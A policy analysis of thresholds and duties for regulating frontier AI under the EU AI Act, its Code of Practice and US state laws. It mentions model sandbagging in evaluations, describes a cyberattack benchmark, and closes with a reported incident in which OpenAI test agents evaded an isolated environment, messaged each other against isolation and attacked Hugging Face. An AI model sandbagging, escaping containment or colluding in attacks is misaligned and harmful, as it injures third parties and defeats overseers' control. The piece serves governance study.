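According to Recital 110 of the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. Without this limit, nearly everyone on the internet would count toward the major models' reach.

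This Joint Research Centre study proposes that any company offering a model through a website, app or programming interface, including a company hosting someone else's open model, should report its monthly users once they exceed a set number. The regulator would add up the reported users for each model and compare the total with a threshold. According to the study, that threshold would probably be in the millions, but a sensible cutoff for reporting would be only thousands of users, so hundreds of companies would probably report. The study acknowledges that neither figure can be set well until reports start to arrive, and it leaves open whether the Act gives anyone the power to demand them.

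Counting users is easiest when people log in to a website. It is harder when they reach the model through a programming interface, because one registered customer may be a company whose app has a million users of its own. Under the study's method, the app's owner reports too. The method does not count people who download a model and run it privately.

Because the count applies to each version of a model, a company could stay below the threshold by dividing its users among several versions. If the threshold were two million users, for example, a company whose chatbot had five million could spread them evenly over three versions. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat near-identical versions as one model.

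Some harms grow with a model's reach because they add up across users. The study's examples are political slant, racial and gender stereotypes, a drift towards American cultural norms, and misinformation on subjects such as climate change. These harms don't require an especially capable model and, according to the study, are almost certainly happening already. A related problem is that if hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on one system, an attack that makes it malfunction affects all of them at once.

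A threshold based on reach misses dangerous models that are rarely used, an objection Google raised during the negotiations on the Act. It also misses a developer's best model while only the developer's staff can use it. The study acknowledges that reach alone is unlikely to cause catastrophes, and it leaves out models with few users in critical places, such as one that helps run a power grid.

A user count is also available only after release, and it can fall as well as rise. As models get more useful and cheaper to run, more of them, including quite weak ones, will probably pass any fixed number of users.

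The Act gives reach a smaller role than the study's proposal would. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must presume under Annex XIII that the model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption is one factor in the decision and doesn't by itself put the model in the upper tier.

A low threshold would also impose the wrong duties. The upper tier requires developers to protect a model's weights against theft, which does nothing about political slant. If a weak chatbot entered the tier because it had many users, its developer would pay for security that the chatbot's risks don't justify. Reach would be a better trigger for duties to test for bias and publish the results.

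### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Their argument goes like this:

1. Models change quickly, so any technical description of the dangerous ones soon goes out of date.
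2. The companies that make the most advanced models change much more slowly, and in the United States there are only five to ten of them.
3. Legislators and regulators understand budgets better than training methods.
4. Some of the risks come from the company's conduct and don't belong to any single model.
5. So the law should identify the companies and regulate how they manage their risks as a whole.

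The fourth step is the most persuasive. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a new training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons and a weak model that has it. Neither might look alarming in a test, but together they could be dangerous.

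They compare this with American financial regulation, where many of a bank's obligations depend on its size. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators examine each product, partly because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after shipping it.

Spending is known early, since a company has a budget before it has a model. A spending threshold also spares small firms. But the California report raises a serious objection to thresholds based on company size: small organisations can make influential and risky models, as DeepSeek demonstrated. Bommasani and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by headcount, while a rule based on ordinary measures of size could cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

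Ball and Ramakrishnan's version counts only spending on AI, so it avoids the second half of that objection, but it still has the DeepSeek problem. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. A company could therefore train a model above California's compute threshold and spend less than a tenth of $1 billion on the training run.

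Spending thresholds also require agreement on what counts as spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game the rules if they are allowed to leave out discarded experiments or count only the final training run. A company-wide annual total makes this somewhat harder, because a failed experiment is still research spending. A company could still move some research into a subsidiary or label it as product development, so the law would have to include affiliates and define research carefully.

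A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated. If a developer's whole budget grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, a company spending $200 million today would pass $1 billion within two years. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) on a draft of the California report warns that any numerical threshold is particularly likely to become obsolete. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that a spending threshold would need changing less often than a technical one, which is plausible.

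Lawfare has published a proposal for a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Such a body could write rules faster than a legislature, but legislators would still have to choose a threshold, because the founding statute would have to define a frontier developer.

### The state laws

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the American advocacy group ARI, identifies three states with laws requiring frontier safety frameworks: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

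SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model upon release and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

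A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which a threshold based on customers would not cover. The law's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

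New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The amended law instead uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California's usual deadline. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

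The change from spending to revenue matters for a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet. It could spend $2 billion on research in a year and have no revenue. A spending threshold would cover it from the start, but a revenue threshold would exempt it from the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. By then, it might have been using a very capable model internally for some time.

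The state laws use company size to decide who must publish a framework, but they do much less to specify what the framework must achieve. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

### Four developers compared

The table applies one version of each trigger to four invented developers. The compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, as in the AI Act. The capability threshold is the combined score of an up-to-date reference model, and the reach threshold is one million monthly users in the EU. The revenue threshold is $500 million, here without any compute condition.

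| Developer | Compute | Capability | Reach | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP: covered | Well above reference: covered | 60 million users: covered | $20 billion: covered |
| Newcomer with an efficient model | 6 × 10^24 FLOP: not covered | Just above reference: covered | 200,000 users: not covered | $30 million: not covered |
| Open-weight developer abroad | 2 × 10^25 FLOP: covered | Just above reference: covered | 400,000 counted users: not covered | $80 million: not covered |
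| University | 5 × 10^23 FLOP: not covered | Far below reference: not covered | 3,000 users: not covered | $2 billion: covered |

All four triggers cover the large laboratory, so that case doesn't help a legislator choose between them. The clearest mistake would be to treat the university like a technology giant, as a rule based on revenue alone would do. Its model is weak, and most of its revenue comes from tuition fees and a hospital. SB 53 avoids this mistake by also requiring 10^26 operations.

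If the newcomer's model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, only the capability trigger covers it, and only if the company runs the tests properly. A developer this far below the compute threshold may have no staff who know how to test for chemical weapons risks. If it skips the tests, the regulator has to find out about the model some other way.

The open-weight developer is easier to check because anyone, including a regulator, can download its model and run the benchmarks. But by then the weights are public, so the developer is harder to stop. The reach figure is also unreliable, because the 400,000 users include only those of companies that host the model, and nobody knows how many others run their own copies. The compute figure might be the developer's own claim, which a European regulator would struggle to verify from abroad.

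On these examples, capability draws the best line. That is partly because the table assumes that everybody knows the scores.

### Combining triggers

A law with two triggers can apply a duty to developers that meet both, or to developers that meet either one. Suppose each trigger misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and that one trigger's mistakes are unrelated to the other's.

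| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either trigger is enough | 4% | 19% |
| Both triggers are needed | 36% | 1% |

SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, which spares small companies and developers of weak models but increases the chance of missing a dangerous model. The AI Act is closer to an "either" rule, since a model can enter the upper tier through the compute presumption or designation by the Commission.

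In practice, compute and revenue triggers tend to miss the same developers. The newcomer escapes the compute trigger because its training was efficient, and a company that needs little compute can also operate with little revenue. Adding a revenue trigger under the "either" rule would therefore catch fewer of the models that the compute trigger misses than the table suggests. A capability test is a better addition because it can identify efficient models that fall below the compute threshold.

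Using triggers in sequence costs less than applying them all at once. Bommasani and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, see compute as at best a first filter. In the example, a filter at 10^25 FLOP would remove the newcomer before anyone had looked at it closely. Lowering the filter to 10^24 would let it through to testing, along with many harmless models. That is tolerable if the next step is a benchmark costing less than $1,000, but much less so if it is a full audit.

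Extra triggers require regulators to collect more data and give companies more definitions to argue about. They may also make it harder for a start-up to tell in advance which obligations will apply to it. An advantage of the AI Act's single numerical threshold is that an engineer can check it in an afternoon.

Giving each duty a suitable trigger would be simpler than having every trigger impose the same list of duties. Planned spending or compute could trigger a duty to secure the model's weights, because a developer knows both before training. Results on tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities could trigger safeguards against misuse, and the number of users could trigger checks for bias. The university would have none of these duties, and the newcomer would have to add safeguards but not pay for bias checks meant for a chatbot with 60 million users.

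## Duties that grow with a model's capabilities

If tests show that the newcomer's efficient model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the law has to state what the company must do about it. Legislators can word such a duty in three ways:

- A fixed rule names an action. The developer must put a particular set of 200 chemistry questions to the model before release and send the regulator the score.
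- A standard names a result. The developer must reduce the risk of chemical attacks to an acceptable level.
- A conditional duty ties a safeguard to an ability. If the model can guide a novice past the difficult steps, the developer must block such requests and have outsiders try to get around the block.

### How each kind of duty ages

Fixed rules are the easiest to follow and enforce. A developer can run the 200 questions in a day and know that it has complied, and the regulator only has to check that the score arrived. But once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, no one can tell from the scores which models are dangerous.

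Standards last longer because a phrase like "an acceptable level of risk" will still mean something in 2035, whatever models exist by then. But a developer can't be sure what "acceptable" means until the regulator objects or a court rules. To prove a breach, the regulator has to show that the risk was too high, and the company will probably have more experts and better access to the model.

AI agents illustrate both effects. The EU's Code of Practice lists autonomy and tool use among the capabilities that developers of the most advanced models must consider, so it covered agents without amendment. The European Commission points to these passages on its AI Act help desk, but calls its views on agents preliminary. Developers therefore know that they must consider what an agent might do, but not exactly what the Commission will accept.

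| | Fixed rule | Standard | Conditional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Fast, once the named action stops being useful | Slow | Slow for the ability, faster for the test and the safeguard |
| Certainty for developers | High | Low | High if the law names a test and a pass mark |
| Proving a breach | Easy | Hard | Easy once both sides accept the test result |

Legislators who write a conditional duty must still choose between a rule and a standard, once for the condition and once for the action it requires. "If the model scores above 60% on this test, encrypt its weights" uses a rule for both. "If the model could materially help an attacker, apply adequate safeguards" uses a standard for both, and is hardly clearer than telling developers to keep the risk acceptable.

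### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argue that regulators should begin with standards, which they call principles, and become more specific over time. At first, the law would require developers to follow high-level principles of safe development. Regulators would closely monitor how developers did so and urgently build their own expertise. As everyone learned which practices worked, regulators would probably turn more of the principles into rules.

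The argument against detailed rules depends on three main assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. If all three are true, a detailed rule written today could easily require the wrong thing, and companies might do only what it requires instead of looking for dangers.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Developers may know best how to test a model, but they also lose money if a test delays its release. Schuett and colleagues want close oversight for this reason, but a new regulator may not have the staff for it. Vague principles are also harder on small companies. And specific rules might never replace them, because companies used to a loose principle have good reason to resist a strict rule.

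Schuett and colleagues' case is strong for a danger such as loss of control, where nobody yet knows the right test, but weak for duties whose content is unlikely to change much, such as a deadline for reporting a death. They accept that the right level of detail varies by requirement.

Anderljung later became a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code of Practice, and the Code largely follows this approach. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators (numerical measures of whether a company is keeping its commitments), and the drafters warned readers not to expect any in the final version.

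### The Code's Safety and Security chapter

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters cover every general-purpose model, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only models in the upper tier (full text on an unofficial website: Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft (European Commission, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). Keeping these commitments isn't conclusive proof that a developer meets its duties under the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until European standards exist.

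#### From framework to test results

The developer first writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. After release, the developer reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it.

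The developer then identifies the model's systemic risks. These always include the four dangers named in the Code, including chemical weapons and harmful manipulation, but the developer must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. A cyber offence scenario might describe how a criminal gang uses a single stolen password to gain control of a hospital's network.

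To analyse these risks, the developer gathers evidence from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the result as a number or in words such as "moderate". Words avoid false precision, but they make it hard for the AI Office to compare companies' estimates.

The Code doesn't name any particular test. It requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and then explains what a good evaluation involves:

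- The testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could. If a criminal gang could give the model hacking tools, the testers must do so too.
- They must reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.
- They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate.
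- Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer searches early and can't find any.

These requirements should last much longer than a named benchmark would. They also leave more room for argument, because two competent testers can disagree about how hard a criminal gang would try.

#### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

The conditional duties come in when the developer decides whether each risk is acceptable. For each of the four dangers that are always on the list, it must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer might write these for cyber offence:

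| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain well-known attacks as a textbook would | Refuse plainly criminal requests |
| 2 | Break into a poorly defended company's network by itself | Also monitor use, close suspicious accounts and have outsiders attack the safeguards |
| 3 | Find unknown flaws in a well-defended hospital's software and exploit them | Also limit access to vetted customers |

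The developer must allow a safety margin for mistakes in its tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that might fail. Under the tiers above, it might treat a model that just misses tier 3 as a tier 3 model.

A developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or recall the model, and then repeat the assessment. METR (2025) turned these steps into a sample framework that developers can adapt. The framework also draws on California's SB 53.

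#### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The Code gives examples of safeguards against misuse, such as filtering a model's answers or opening access in stages, but leaves the choice to the developer. The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning if the developer releases the model in a way that allows it.

The Code is much more specific about theft. The developer must at least protect the model against insiders and a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The hackers already have substantial tools for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. The Code lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and background checks on staff who might get access to the weights. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI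 Office.

This is a sensible way to combine a rule with a standard. A company that follows the list can be fairly confident that it complies, and one with a better method can use that method without waiting for someone to amend the list.

#### Reports and responsibility

Before release, the developer writes a report on the model for the AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must also include the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can read some of what the model wrote. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.

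The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the reasoning in it, such as an incident or a large increase in the computing power the model uses to answer. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The developer has to report an incident within the number of days listed below after it learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

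| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A regulator needs little more than two dates to prove that a report was late, although the company may dispute when it learned that its model was involved.

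The Code also divides responsibility for risk among four roles: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing it day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. An executive in charge of monitoring can't also run research or product development, so that one person doesn't have to choose between launching a product on time and reporting that it is dangerous.

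Developers still had questions about these instructions. More than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out to explain how to interpret them and supplied a detailed checklist for the four roles. If developers and the AI Office use the checklist, a fairly general commitment will start to work more like a rule, much as Schuett and colleagues proposed, without a change to the Code.

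### Where the Code asks for less

Full assessments take a lot of resources, so the Code doesn't require one at every stage. During development, the developer can use lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it chooses in advance, perhaps each time training compute doubles. It must do a full assessment before release and again if the reasoning in its report no longer holds. It can reuse earlier work that still fits the risks.

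A developer also has less to do if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose a company fully assessed model A last year, found its risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office. It now wants to release model B, a cheaper version. B counts as similarly safe for a given risk if:

1. the company foresees no materially different way for B to cause the harm;
2. B scores no higher than A, apart from negligible differences, on light tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability;
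3. nothing else known about B, such as weaker safeguards, suggests a materially higher risk.

The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If B is similarly safe for every risk, the company also avoids the six-monthly updates. The company compares the models separately for each risk, so B could qualify for chemical weapons but not for cyber offence if it is a better programmer than A. If A later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another model to compare B with or to complete the steps it skipped.

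This fits the necessity test well, since a second full assessment of nearly the same model would probably reveal little. One weakness is that models already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as the reference model without having gone through the Code's process. There must be no reasonable grounds to think such a model's risks are unacceptable, but a developer that never examined the model closely may not have found any.

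The concession also helps established companies more than newcomers. The developer must know a lot about the reference model, which is easy if it made the model itself. A start-up releasing its first model has no earlier one to use, and it can't get enough information about a rival's closed model. An open model might work, but the published weights may not provide enough information either.

Smaller companies may put less detail in their reports, assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. They still have to test their models and keep the risks acceptable. The company of 40 people with a highly capable open model would therefore have less paperwork than OpenAI, but it couldn't release a model it judged too dangerous.

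The security commitment separately exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the Code doesn't specify whether "less capable" means in general or in every dangerous field, and a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at chemistry.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they warn that the compute threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. The "similarly safe" provisions would reduce the work for some developers of ordinary models, but each company would still need a framework and a way to show that its model qualified.

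### Forecasting the next tier

Some safeguards take months to build, so a developer that starts on them only when its model reaches a new tier may have to delay the release or go ahead without them. The Code therefore requires each developer to estimate in its framework when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. For example, if its best model is at tier 2 for cyber offence, the developer must estimate when it will have one at tier 3.

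The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the developer must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. METR (2025) gave these estimates their own section in a sample framework based on the Code.

One simple method uses the length of task a model can complete. If this length doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a given level is

t = d × log₂(H/h)

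where d is the doubling time, h is the length the model can manage now, and H is the length at which the next tier begins. Suppose the current model manages ten-hour tasks, and the developer has decided that tier 3 begins at 40 hours. That is two doublings. At METR's estimate of about seven months per doubling since 2019, the model would reach tier 3 in 14 months. At its estimate of 89 days since 2024, it would take about six months.

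If the tier 3 safeguards take nine months to build, the developer is already three months late under the faster estimate and can wait another five months under the slower one. A careful developer would start now, because starting too early costs some money, while starting too late could leave a dangerous model without protection. The forecast can therefore be useful even though it is very uncertain.

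Developers have some reason to forecast late dates, because an early date could raise awkward questions about why their safeguards aren't ready. Punishing wrong forecasts would probably make this worse by encouraging companies to give ranges too wide to be wrong. The AI Office could compare several companies' forecasts and ask any company whose forecast is an outlier to explain it. To do this well, it needs staff who follow the technology closely. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs found that nobody at the AI Office had that job, and recommended creating a unit for it.

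The Code also allows developers to use aggregate forecasts made with other companies. Pooling estimates would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient date, and could give a small developer a forecast it couldn't afford to make alone. But an average can hide the company that is furthest ahead. If four developers expect to reach tier 3 in two years and a fifth expects to reach it in four months, the average is 20 months, long after the first dangerous model is expected.

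Information about how people use existing models can improve these estimates, and under the Code, developers should make their best efforts to collect it. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it, discussed this kind of monitoring in July 2026. According to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained how data on real use can supplement pre-release tests. For instance, if customers connect a model to hacking tools that the developer never tested it with, the model may be closer to tier 3 than the tests suggested.

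### A cyber test applied to models from 2024 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models on a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert well over ten hours. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In April 2026, the institute published results on the same network for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

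| Model | Tokens allowed per attempt | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Completed the whole attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | about 16 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | In 3 of 10 attempts |

Suppose a 2024 law had required developers to run this test with 10 million tokens per attempt and report the score. OpenAI would have reported 1.7 for GPT-4o, and Anthropic would have reported 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Both would have complied, and so would the developer of a model that completed every attack, because the law would have required only a report. The token limit would also have become outdated, since Opus 4.6 got much further with ten times as many tokens, which a serious criminal gang could probably afford.

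Suppose the law had instead contained a conditional duty: if a model completes the whole attack at least once in ten attempts, using as many tokens as a well-funded gang could buy, its developer must limit access to vetted customers until outside testers find its safeguards strong enough. This duty would have restricted access to Mythos Preview but not to GPT-4o or Opus 4.6.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without such a law. Mondaq reports that the company gave access only to selected partners, partly to give defenders time to prepare, and notes that staged access is among the safeguards the Code suggests. The conditional duty would have required the same of a developer that preferred to sell the model to everyone at once.

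The pass mark needs care because luck affects the result. A model that completes the attack in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to about 4%. A law that specified only ten attempts would miss many models that should be restricted, and a developer could repeat the test until its model failed all ten.

The simulated network also has no defenders watching for intruders, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company. The conditional duty might therefore restrict some models too early. That seems tolerable if the restriction lasts only until the safeguards pass their tests, but a permanent restriction would be a serious mistake.

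A saturated test will still show that a model has passed the threshold, so the conditional duty can outlast the benchmark's usefulness for ranking models. The safeguard may become less effective sooner. If any developer publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, criminals can download it, and limiting access to other models will achieve much less.

### When developers write their own limits

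The Code makes safeguards conditional on a model's capability tier, but it lets developers define the tiers, choose the safeguards and decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could avoid expensive safeguards by setting the limits for a tier very high at the start, or by redefining the tier when its model is about to reach it.

Anthropic's policy is the most prominent example of a developer loosening a limit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and the publication Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

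Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a serious argument, but it was already available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Developers are least likely to keep voluntary limits when competition is strongest.

A law can set a minimum that binds competitors too. Anthropic's reasoning then supports regulation, since a company loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop at the same point. But the EU's minimum doesn't apply to a company that keeps its models out of Europe.

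Anthropic has also signed the Code, so it is still committed to proceeding only when risks are acceptable, even though it changed its own policy. But the company decides which risks are acceptable, at least until the AI Office challenges its judgment.

The Signatory Taskforce discussed a related loophole in July 2026. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to go ahead with a riskier model because a competitor has already released something similar. CADE Project reports that the AI Office would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that a developer would have to document the competing model it was relying on and the checks it would still carry out. The AI Office had not yet settled on a method for judging these claims.

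It makes some sense to judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that from models already available. If anyone can download a model that plans cyberattacks, a second model with the same ability and no more may add little danger. But this reasoning fails when competitors repeatedly use it to justify slightly more dangerous models. Suppose developer A releases a model slightly more dangerous than B's because B's is already available, and B then does the same to A. After ten such releases, each adding only a little risk, both companies may be far above the limit they started with. Comparing each new model with a fixed level of danger, as well as with the competitor's latest model, would prevent this.

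The Code makes it harder to loosen a limit quietly. A developer that changes its framework must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. It must also keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond developers' accepted best practice. The AI Office could therefore cite published research on stronger safeguards even if every developer weakened its own.

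The AI Office could set a firmer minimum by writing at least one tier for each of the four dangers, specifying the ability, the test and the least a developer must do. For cyber offence, that could be the conditional duty from the network example, with enough attempts at the test that luck would have little effect on the result. Developers could still add stricter tiers. The AI Office would have to replace the test as attackers and models changed, but no company could escape the restriction by rewriting its framework just before a launch.

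## When duties begin and when a changed model counts as new

A rule that limits who may buy a model has no effect until the developer starts selling it, and by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. He also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a two-month lead means the internal models can complete tasks about 40% longer.

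A law can attach duties at any of five points in a model's life.

| Point | What a regulator can know | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer commits money and chips | The planned compute and schedule, but no test results | Almost everything, including the training run |
| Training | Compute used so far, and test results from unfinished versions | Theft of the weights, and any use of the finished model |
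| Internal use | Full test results, and what staff let the model do | Release, and further harm from internal use |
| Release | The developer's risk report and the results of outside tests | Wider use of a hosted model, but very little once the weights are public |
| Later modification | Incidents, and how people really use the model | Further use of hosted versions, but not of downloaded copies |

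The earlier a duty begins, the more harm it can prevent, but the less anyone knows about how likely that harm is. Light duties that make sense for any very large model, such as telling the regulator about the training run and protecting the weights, can come first. Safeguards against a particular danger mostly have to wait for test results.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, went further. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have required developers to have a full safety and security protocol and a way to shut the model down before they began training. A shutdown mechanism is useful whatever the tests later show, but a protocol written that early has to cover dangers the model may turn out not to have.

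### Notice before training starts

One of the AI Act's earliest duties is in Article 52, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they will nearly always learn this before the model reaches the threshold.

A training run like that of Llama 3.1 405B would pass 10^25 FLOP on about day 18 and finish on day 67. If the two-week notice period started when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, notice would be due on day 32, when training was almost half done. If the period started when the developer knew the run would pass that threshold, and the developer knew ten days before training began, notice would be due on day 4.

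It is harder to say when a developer "knows", because its compute estimate improves gradually. According to Erben and colleagues, a company plans its infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, when it has only a rough idea of the model's size. It settles the design 1 to 3 months before training, and runs small experiments 2 to 6 weeks before to make the compute estimate more reliable. Then it commits its chips to a final plan. Erben and colleagues would require notification at this last step, when the estimate is reliable but the company hasn't yet used most of the compute.

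They estimate that developers make this commitment between a few days and four weeks before training. With the two-week allowance, a developer that commits three days ahead could notify the Commission as late as eleven days into the run. If legislators want notice before training, they should count the deadline back from the planned start.

The notice would give the number and type of chips, how efficiently the developer expects them to run, and the shortest and longest likely training times. The developer would provide more detail after training, and again once the model was final. The AI Office can use the first notice to start arranging for people to test the model, although it can't judge the model's dangers from this information. Erben and colleagues also mention a more demanding idea, in which the developer predicts the model's later test results from early ones. If the predictions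 are badly wrong, the developer doesn't understand its model well, and the regulator could impose further requirements.

Early notice makes it harder to claim an exemption. A provider that wants to show its model won't match the most advanced ones has nothing to test yet, so it can do little more than compare the design with existing models.

A developer's plans can also change. Suppose the company of 40 people stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, finds the model disappointing and decides to train for two more weeks, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks for notification start on the day it decides, so the notice may not be due until the extra training ends. Other developers may come to train their models continuously, with no start date to count from. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers notify when they commit to a training programme they expect to pass the threshold within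 a set period.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The Act's definition of a provider assumes that a model will be placed on the market, but in July 2026, a model that OpenAI did not intend to release helped attack another company.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect their full abilities. Starting on 8 July, agents got around the controls and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended this and describes it as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

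The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally. The prototype was responsible for much of the activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published.

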